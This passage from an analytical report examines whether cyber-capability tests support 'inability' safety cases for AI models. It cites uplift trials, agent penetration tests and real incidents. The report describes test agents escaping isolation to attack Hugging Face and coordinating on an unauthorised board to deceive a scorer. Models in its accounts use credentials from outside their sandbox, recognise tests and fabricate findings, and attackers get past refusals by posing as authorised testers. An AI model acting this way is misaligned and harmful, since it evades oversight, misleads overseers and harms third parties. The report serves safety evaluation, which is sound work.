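| An attacker can afford only a few long runs | Prices fall sharply | Recalculate how many failed runs are necessary |
| Targets have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit | Researchers publish a serious flaw in widely used software | Reconsider the attack scenarios |

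Triggers for retesting work only if the developer notices the event. A criminal group is unlikely to announce that it has built a better scaffold, and a state may keep one secret for years. The developer should therefore also retest on a fixed schedule, using the best public tools.

Revision can also be too slow. Six people, each working about one day a week, took three months to complete the external review of Google DeepMind's case. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the frontier time horizon would grow by more than half in that time. Maintainers of a cyber case could save time by reviewing only the affected assumptions, but to do that they need the written record that the workshop report recommends.

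The developer of a hosted model should decide in advance what to do during a review. It could restrict access as soon as a review is triggered, and restore it if the new tests support the inability claim. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, but it can warn the companies most at risk and avoid using the same failed assumption to justify its next release.

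## Whether test results predict real attacks

A test has predictive validity when its scores forecast the outcome people care about, as when an entrance exam forecasts university grades. For a cyber test, that means models with higher scores should give real attackers more help, and models judged unable should not turn up in serious attacks. Even monthly retesting with the best public tools does not guarantee predictive validity.

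An inability case depends directly on the second condition. The first matters too, because if scores were unrelated to how much a model helps attackers, no score threshold could separate harmless models from dangerous ones.

### What data would settle it

Researchers could test whether scores predict how much a model helps attackers by giving several models with different scores to comparable groups of people. The models would have their safeguards removed, and each group would attack the same realistic targets. Another group would have only internet search. A trial of one model can measure how much that model helps, but it can't show whether models with higher scores help more.

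To check the second condition, researchers would need a list of models that someone had judged unable, and they would need to know which model was used in each serious attack. Investigators often can't determine this. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and it names the model in 119 of them. Its compilers warn that it covers only published reports, so it omits attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up.

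The gaps are probably not random. A company that hosts a model has records of what its customers do with it, but nobody has such records for a model that an attacker runs on private hardware. Investigators are therefore less likely to identify models with public weights, which are the models for which an inability argument matters most. If a developer wrongly cleared one, attackers could use it for a long time without anyone linking it to their attacks.

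Safeguards also affect which models attackers choose. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the security company Acronis uncovered one hacker's campaign against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped him build his infrastructure but refused to carry out attacks, so he turned to weaker models that he ran himself.

Incident counts alone could mislead because they also depend on which model attackers choose. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time with a strong model and 10% of the time with a weak one. Because the strong model usually refuses, criminals make 100 attempts with it and 900 with the weak one. This leads to 30 successful attacks with the strong model and 90 with the weak one. The weak model appears three times as dangerous, although each attempt with it is only a third as likely to succeed. Researchers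 could correct for this if they knew about the failed attempts, but attackers and victims rarely report those.

### Trials with people

Human uplift trials avoid most of these problems because the researchers choose the model and see the failures. Meta ran one in 2024 for its CyberSecEval 3 report. Sixty-two employees, half of them with experience in offensive security, attacked one practice system using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model, even though everyone used it second, when practice should have improved their results. Llama 3 405B is now obsolete, and the result can't support a claim about newer models.

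Small trials can easily miss a large effect. If 10% of non-experts complete an attack alone and 20% complete it with a model, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 people in each group, they would usually miss it. A developer who reports "no significant uplift" from a small trial should therefore publish the largest uplift consistent with the data.

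*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 58 people, 34 detecting phishing emails and 24 detecting intrusions. Working with a language model reduced false alarms in the phishing task and missed attacks in the intrusion task. Users relied more on the model's feedback when the tasks were complex. This is some evidence that a model can supply judgement that non-experts lack, but the trial doesn't measure uplift for attackers, because recognising an attack is different from carrying one out.

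Developers mostly test models without human users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes six cyber tests, none of which compares how people perform with and without the model. Yet in 197 of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI assisted a person who did the rest. The compilers classify another 67 as semi-autonomous and the remaining 25 as run by AI on its own.

Trials could also separate two kinds of help that the template's definition of uplift combines. A model can teach someone to exploit a flaw without further help, or it can act as an agent and do the work for them. Researchers could tell these apart by taking the model away at the end of the trial and giving participants a new task. The difference matters for a hosted model because a developer who bans an attacker stops the agent's work but can't remove the skills the attacker has learned.

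Automated tests can measure much of the labour a model could do for an attacker, but almost none of the skill it could teach one. A developer who relies on these tests alone could show that an agent can't complete an attack, but couldn't show that a novice would still be a novice after several weeks of asking the model questions.

### Ten professionals on a live network

Comparisons of agents with professionals test another step in the argument, that performance in exercises predicts performance on real systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes one such comparison on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities, gave them student-level accounts and asked them to work for at least ten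 hours. On the same network, they tested several existing agents and ARTEMIS, a new scaffold in which a supervisor directs many agents in parallel.

Lin and colleagues gave each finding points for technical complexity and between 1 and 8 points for severity, then added up the points. The ten professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. ARTEMIS outscored nine of them when it used a mixture of models from three companies (95.2) and five when it used GPT-5 alone (53.2).

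The researchers also ran ARTEMIS with GPT-5 on Cybench, the capture-the-flag tasks from earlier sections. This gives a direct but very small test of whether results on the exercises predicted results on the live network. CyAgent in the table is a simpler scaffold.

| Agent | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
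| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The first two agents both used GPT-5, with different scaffolds, and were nearly equal on Cybench, but one scored almost three times as high as the other on the live network. A developer who had tested them only on Cybench would have concluded that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered. CyAgent also did worse on the live network with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, although it did clearly better with GPT-5 on Cybench.

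Much of the difference came from persistence. CyAgent stopped in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked throughout the ten hours that the researchers scored. Each Cybench task involves a single machine and has one clear goal, so an agent gains little from managing a long search well. Lin and colleagues had not expected ARTEMIS to do much better on these tasks, because it improves planning without adding any security knowledge.

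Incalmo, the toolkit that worked well on simulated networks in the previous section, found nothing on the university network when run with GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task plan, which stalled during early reconnaissance. A high score in a simulation can evidently depend on how well the tools fit that simulation.

Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, also found nothing, but only because they refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused.

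Lin and colleagues chose four of the flaws that the professionals found and ARTEMIS missed, then gave ARTEMIS, running GPT-5, hints of varying detail about each. It found each flaw at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS was limited more by failing to recognise promising patterns than by lacking the skill to exploit them. A knowledgeable person could point out those patterns, so the agent's score when working alone probably understates what the two could do together.

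The network was live, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked, which made the work easier than a real attack. The test was also shorter than most professional engagements, which usually last one to two weeks, and this made the work harder. The sample was too small for useful statistical tests. The scoring rewarded many complex findings, but an attacker may need only one. Even the lowest-scoring professional found a critical flaw that gave system or administrator access, so an agent with a low total could still be dangerous if one of its few findings was a similar flaw.

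### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that, unlike the attackers the university invited, had no permission to attack its targets. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that the group was using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

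Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided what to steal.

The report doesn't identify the version of Claude, so nobody can match the campaign to specific test results. Lin and colleagues list Cybench scores of 35% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had already released. If the group used one of these, a model that failed more than 60% of a standard set of exercises did most of the work in several successful intrusions. Lin and colleagues also point out that leading models still scored around 50% or lower on benchmarks in general while criminals and states were using AI successfully.

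The campaign shows that a model with a modest score on exercises can still give substantial help to a skilled attacker. A developer who had cleared the model based on that score would have been wrong. The campaign doesn't show that Anthropic's tests gave a false result, because Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal cyber threshold and so it had not published a finding of inability.

Almost all the help Claude gave the state-sponsored group was labour. The group presumably already had capable people, and it relied mainly on standard open-source security tools. Under the template's definition, Claude may not have given the group any uplift, because nothing suggests that the group moved up a tier. Anthropic believes that less experienced groups could now run attacks like this, but it did not observe this in the campaign.

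There were also signs that the model was less capable than its share of the work suggests. In the real attack, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. ARTEMIS had the same weakness in the live test on the university network, where only six of its 11 submissions with GPT-5 were valid. A capture-the-flag score would not have revealed this problem, because a false claim earns no points.

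Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude. The confirmed successes show that the model could take part in serious attacks, but not how much it helped.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Recent test results are public for the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI rated the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical for cyber risk. Sol had solved 96.7% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, but it had not produced a complete working exploit in tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI described Sol as "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

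While OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities, they escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

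The two statements concern different models, so they don't contradict each other. An internal research model, which the system card did not cover, led the attack. It was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate, estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that other agents had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to get further into the system failed.

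Read narrowly, OpenAI's claim about Sol is consistent with the incident, because Sol did not carry out the attack by itself. But the claim was a poor guide to what Sol could take part in. The tests covered a model working without a stronger partner, while in the real attack Sol agents could use credentials and techniques that others had shared. OpenAI had cautioned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

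"Hardened" also covers very different targets. OpenAI had tested Sol on software such as web browsers, where specialists have spent years removing flaws. A company's network is also vulnerable to the mistakes of everyone who uses it. The agents at Hugging Face began with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, then exploited flaws in the company's own systems. An agent that can't break into a browser may still be able to break into a company this way.

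OpenAI's High rating fits the incident better than the word "unable". The system card defines High to include automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and Hugging Face could plausibly count as one. Readers would have expected roughly this level of danger from OpenAI's models if they relied on the rating, but might not have if they relied on the summary.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' reasoning and messages. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in this test had not been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents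 discussed on the board were among those 198.

A test that recorded only whether each agent solved its task would therefore have recorded failures for agents that were helping to break into a real company. It would also have treated each agent as working alone, but Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached goals similar agents probably could not have reached on their own.

No human attacker was involved, so the incident is evidence about the agents' own abilities, not about uplift. OpenAI had also disabled the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, the agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of a finished product. This drop is a reason to trust the safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the agents are unable to carry out attacks.

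The evidence is unusually detailed. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, they did not check OpenAI's account of the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their own account. They report that OpenAI made no unexplained redactions that were important to their conclusions.

### Criminal attacks in late 2026

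Criminal campaigns reported in the autumn of 2026 give a better idea of ordinary misuse, but the evidence is much weaker. According to the security company Straiker, CyberCartel, a group that has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012, used Claude, Grok and Kimi agents to target more than 400 financial institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that these were targets, not confirmed break-ins, and that nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* nevertheless describes thefts from all of them.

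The attackers reportedly told the models they were authorised testers. If one model refused a request, they switched to another or used attack code they had already written. They did not appear to use Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had done well on AISI's ranges. Claude, Grok and Kimi are each a family of models that vary widely in ability, so researchers can't tell from these names alone which test scores to compare with the campaign.

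In October, another operation used 44 AI agents to look for weaknesses in at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers, from the company TrendAI, did not identify the models. The case therefore can't be used to test either condition of predictive validity, but it shows that criminals are automating more of their work.

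In November, India's national cyber agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Such attacks may require abilities that tests of finding and exploiting software flaws don't measure, so a model could fail every one of those tests and still help with the attacks.

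Cases from just before this period suggest a similar use of AI. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator automated more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* describes a criminal who broke into a company's cloud systems and then used AI to collect thousands of login details in under six hours. But Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets.

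By then, models had been completing simulated network attacks without human help for several months. Google's observation is some evidence that strong test scores had not carried over to criminal use, but there are several possible reasons for this. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, while criminals usually use them with safeguards on. Google also sees only part of what attackers do. And criminals may not need full autonomy when a few minutes of human attention make an attack more reliable.

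Nicholas Butts, who directs Microsoft's policy on AI and cybersecurity, told NDTV that attackers still get in through easy, long-known vulnerabilities and then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. He said that states experimenting with AI were still far from matching the best human hackers. This is one official's judgement rather than a measurement. If he is right, scores on the hardest exploitation tasks may be poor predictors of how much harm criminals cause, because most criminals don't need to be able to do such difficult tasks.

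### What so few cases can support

AI's role in reported attacks has grown as test scores have risen steeply. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI did attack work autonomously or semi-autonomously in 13 of 80 reported cases (16%) in 2025, and in 79 of 177 (45%) by mid-November 2026. But over the same period AI also became cheaper and more widely used, scaffolds improved, and investigators had more reason to look for AI involvement. These changes could have produced much of the increase even if the tests measured nothing relevant. The incident data also has limits. Only 57 of the 289 incidents in *AI Hacking Incidents* have reports from two or more independent publishers, and some of the companies that investigate them also sell protection against such attacks.

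The closer comparisons are too few for a meaningful correlation. Lin and colleagues report scores on both Cybench and a live network for three agents, two of which use the same model. No model version has been confirmed for GTG-1002. In the Hugging Face case, the model with published scores played a small part. These cases can disprove specific assumptions, such as that similar scores on exercises mean similar performance on real networks, but they can't show how often the tests correctly predict performance in real attacks.

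Almost nobody has tested the second condition, because developers have made few clear claims of inability that an incident could contradict. A short run of reassuring incidents would prove little. Suppose investigators identified the models used in five randomly chosen serious attacks and found that nobody had judged any of them unable. By the formula used earlier for failed test runs, models judged unable could still be involved in up to 45% of such attacks, at 95% confidence. Real samples are also biased toward hosted models, which investigators can identify more easily.

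A single attack can refute an inability claim if investigators know which model the attackers used and what it contributed. Developers could make such checks possible by publishing, for each serious incident, the exact model version, its earlier test scores, the scaffold, the work people did and the failed attempts. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 covers the division of work between people and the model well but leaves out the model version, so outsiders can't tell which test scores to compare with the attack.

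## How much confidence the argument can carry, and when developers give it up

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before real attacks can refute the claim that the model is incapable of them. It therefore needs to judge how likely the whole argument is to hold. The conclusion depends on every step, so it can be doubtful even when each step is fairly convincing by itself.

### How small doubts combine

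Barrett and colleagues calculated the effect for a small part of the cyber template using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for assessing safety cases. From the branch on novel attacks, they chose the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

Three sub-claims support the main claim, and each has a side-claim that its evidence is trustworthy. Another side-claim is that the three sub-claims together are enough to support the main claim. Barrett and colleagues made up a probability for each of these seven components.

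| Component | Probability given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three sub-claims together are enough | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The product method multiplies everything:

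0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17

Barrett and colleagues round this to 0.2. The more pessimistic "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubt in each component and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5

A negative probability has no meaning, so this result counts as 0. All seven components were at least 0.6, but confidence in the claim is 0.17 by one method and 0 by the other.

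Barrett and colleagues then asked what confidence *p* a developer would need in each of the seven components to reach 95% overall, if *p* were the same for all of them. The product method requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, and the sum of doubts requires 7*p* − 6 = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. The researchers think this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims, and a complete safety case has many more parts. By the product method, a case with 20 components would need 99.7% in each, and one with 50 would need 99.9%.

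Barrett and colleagues did not calculate confidence in the inability branch, but the same arithmetic applies. In the invented example earlier, six side-claims connected the test scores to the top claim. A developer who was 90% sure of each would have 53% confidence in the whole chain.

The result is the chance that the argument supports its conclusion. The conclusion can be true even if the argument is bad, so a low result does not mean that the model is probably dangerous.

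### Objections to the arithmetic

The product method assumes that the sub-claims are independent, and they usually aren't. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown may all depend on the same budget and people, so the three sub-claims could hold or fail together. That would make the overall confidence higher than the product.

They say the sum of doubts assumes independence too, but that method gives a valid lower limit without it, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The upper limit is 60%, the confidence in the weakest component, which would apply if all the doubts overlapped completely. The seven numbers are therefore compatible with any overall confidence from 0 to 60%, depending on how the components are related.

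Both methods also penalise thoroughness. Every claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a developer can raise the total by writing down fewer claims. Leaving the three side-claims about evidence out of the example would double the product to 0.35 without improving the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figure upwards if a case proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

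Multiplying also ignores the way separate lines of evidence can reinforce each other. Suppose a developer has two arguments that a model can't find new software flaws. One is that the model fails very easy tasks that any such work would include, and the other is that the developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. Either argument is enough by itself if it is sound, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If they fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. If half of the doubt about each comes from a shared cause, such as a mistake about which skills the work requires, that chance falls to 89%.

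For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers for comparisons and not as absolute values, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In their example, removing the doubt about slow detection would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while removing the doubt about whether executives would shut down a profitable model would raise it only to 0.20. A developer with time to investigate only one of these doubts should probably choose detection.

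Under Assurance 2.0, an assessor checks the logic before calculating anything. An unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported until the developer refutes the defeater, changes the system or the argument, or explicitly accepts the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues count eight defeaters in the template by Goemans and colleagues. A developer who copied the template without resolving them would have an unsupported top claim, however high the probabilities in the argument were. Accepting the risk requires estimating the likelihood and severity of the harm, which is nearly impossible for attacks that nobody has imagined.

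### What outside reviewers add

Developers who assess their own cases may overlook doubts that would delay a release. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant thought the reviewers succeeded partly because they weren't strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review that applied the same approach to AI. The six reviewers say they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They needed about four person-months and had little contact with Google DeepMind.

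The reviewers found that the case left the system undefined and gave no justified period of validity, two faults discussed earlier in connection with changes after release. The case also never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

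A central premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Google DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. As counterexamples, the reviewers cite the CrowdStrike failure and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike failure is the better counterexample because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half of what the reviewers' own definition of severe harm requires.

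The reviewers also judged that the test evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the relevant abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

A cyber case would share some of these faults.

| Fault in the scheming case | Would a cyber case share it? |
|---|---|
| It does not say whether the system includes scaffolds, memory and tools | Yes, unless the developer lists what the claim covers |
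| It gives no justified period of validity | Probably, because the template provides for revision but leaves the timing to the developer |
| It does not define the harm | Partly, because the template defines uplift but leaves "unacceptable" to others |
| A key premise has counterexamples | Possibly, with the premise about the easiest attacks most at risk |
| The tests say little about deployment | Yes, because proxy tasks have the same problem |
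| Side-claims are missing | Less likely, because the template states them |

How long an inability case stays valid matters especially for cyber risk. Engadget reports that after the Astra models solved the Zero Energy range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An inability case that relied on such an analysis to describe its targets would therefore need revising.

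A review like this one can also take longer than the gap between releases, which was 69 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor. A developer could shorten the process by giving reviewers the argument before the test results exist, so they can look for missing scenarios and undefined terms while the developer finishes training the model.

The reviewers doubt that tests of a model's behaviour could ever be enough for the most serious decisions. They argue that without some understanding of how the system works inside, or evidence about how the company built and manages it, tests can't provide the assurance that other safety-critical industries expect.

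### Confidence near the threshold

When the AI Security Institute announced the cyber template in 2024, it limited the argument to models with "low enough capabilities". It said that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. A developer then has more reason to worry that the tests don't represent real attacks, that a model below the threshold could still be dangerous, or that the model is hiding some of its ability.

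The distance between a model's score and the threshold matters because testers may miss some of what the model can do. Suppose the threshold is 35%. If a model scores 5% in testing, an attacker would have to get seven times that score from it to reach the threshold. If it scores 30%, an improvement of one-sixth is enough. An ordinary oversight could therefore overturn the result only for the stronger model, even if the testers worked equally hard on both.

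As the Bayesian example showed, the same failed test also leaves more doubt about a model whose predecessors nearly reached the line.

The institute did not say how close to the threshold is too close. Confidence declines gradually, but a release decision is usually yes or no, so someone has to choose when the argument is no longer good enough. A developer could decide in advance, for example, to stop relying on inability once a model scores more than half the threshold.

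### What developers decided in 2026

OpenAI gave up the inability argument in stages. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, applying the safeguards without having shown that the model had reached the High threshold.

In July, OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High. It claimed only that they were below Critical, its top level, and no longer that they were too weak to need cyber safeguards.

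On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. This was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It then released GPT-6 Astra with added protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

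OpenAI also gave the Critical rating to two further releases in November, GPT-6 Cyber and the GPT-6.2 models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* notes that OpenAI had rated that specialist model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High. The rating for the GPT-6.2 models appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November.

OpenAI's framework has no higher cyber threshold, so OpenAI can no longer argue that these models fall below one. Further progress in hacking ability won't trigger a new level of precautions. The blogger thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level to test for.

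Anthropic reached a similar position, giving up the inability argument for cyber risk without announcing that a model had crossed a formal line. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, acknowledges that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of an inability claim. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reported the strongest cyber results of any model the company had released, but discussed them separately from the risks evaluated under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 5.2, released in November, kept strong cyber safeguards on the public model.

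Google DeepMind's scheming case doesn't show whether the company considers its 2026 models unable to help hackers.

### Proving danger or proving inability

OpenAI's statement of 7 August shows why the burden of proof matters. A developer that requires proof of danger takes special precautions only once the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold. A developer that requires proof of inability takes them until the evidence rules that out. Both would treat a model that fails everything as harmless and a model that completes the attack as dangerous, but they would disagree about models in between. Astra was in between for 25 days, and if OpenAI had required proof of danger, it would have had no reason before September to pause work on the model.

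The better rule depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose precautions cost *C*, releasing a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of *L*, and the precautions would prevent that loss. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the precautions are worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the precautions, a developer should take them whenever the probability that the model is capable is above 2%. In the earlier Bayesian example, a model that failed its test still had an 8% chance of being capable, so the failed test would not justify dropping the precautions. If the loss would be only five times the cost, the threshold would be 20%, and the failed test would justify dropping them. Precautions that work only part of the time are worth less, which raises the threshold.

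Requiring proof of inability means little unless the developer states how much confidence it needs. Without a stated standard, it can declare a capability excluded whenever that is convenient. But almost no model would meet a standard of 95% confidence calculated with the product method.

Announcements often leave it unclear which rule a company is using. In July, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 models "do not reach" Critical. That could mean that the evidence excluded Critical capability, or only that the tests had not shown it. "Cannot rule out", the wording used for Astra, is clearer because it means the evidence is insufficient to show either that the model has the capability in question or that it lacks it.

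thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a related complaint about Anthropic's decisions on biological risk. Scores rise with each model, and the company then decides whether the rise is enough to cross a threshold, without saying what score would have been. He mostly agrees with the decisions, but an outsider can't tell what result would have led to a different one. The same complaint would apply to a cyber determination that had no numerical threshold.

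Treating a model as dangerous out of precaution, as OpenAI did in February, avoids a difficult measurement. But outsiders learn less, because a model rated High as a precaution could be just below the threshold or well above it. A developer that has already accepted the safeguards also has less reason to pay for the expensive tests that would show which. It should still run them, because it needs to know how close the model is to the next threshold.

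### What replaces the argument

Once a developer accepts that a model is capable, it has to argue that something other than inability will prevent harm. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI both deal with malicious users partly by giving different people different levels of access. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to reduce cyber refusals only for members of that programme, who are approved separately.

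Fable, the public version, uses automatic classifiers to look for dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when these classifiers block a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than version 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because either fewer false alarms or more missed attacks could cause it. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests get through.

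Repeated attempts are a problem for safeguards as well as for inability claims. At the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra, an attacker who made ten independent attempts to bypass the refusals would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and monitoring to the model's own refusals, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These layers can stop an attacker who keeps trying, whereas developers making an inability argument cannot assume that anything will stop the attacker.

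Someone who gets past the safeguards still has to carry out the attack. Mathur quotes AISI's point that an attacker would also need to gain initial access to a target and avoid or outpace its defenders. The Zero Energy results don't show how much protection defenders provide, because the range had no defenders.

Evidence about harmful actions by the model itself comes from tests that tempt it to break rules. OpenAI gave models difficult hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model), and most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did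 so in 3.1%.

These tests measure how a model tends to behave, so they support a claim of trustworthiness, not one of inability. The evidence is also weaker if models recognise the tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In September, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

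### Inability claims that survive

Arguments about safeguards still depend on what a model can't do. In 2024, the AI Security Institute gave the example of a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse and also has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings, the first of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

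Several other decisions in 2026 rested on claims with the same form, that testers looked for something and did not find it.

| Claim | What it supports | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol can't attack hardened targets alone | Applying the safeguards for High, not Critical | A partner model supplies the missing skill |
| Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare experts in developing novel biological or chemical weapons | Keeping the existing biological safeguards | Users get more out of the model than the testers did |
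| GPT-6.2 Sol is below High for AI self-improvement | Rating it lower than GPT-6.2 Astra in this area | The tests understate its ability |
| Testers found no critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards | Offering the model to the public | Attackers search longer than the testers |

The claim about Fable's safeguards is really about the testers' ability, but it has the same weakness as a claim about the model's.

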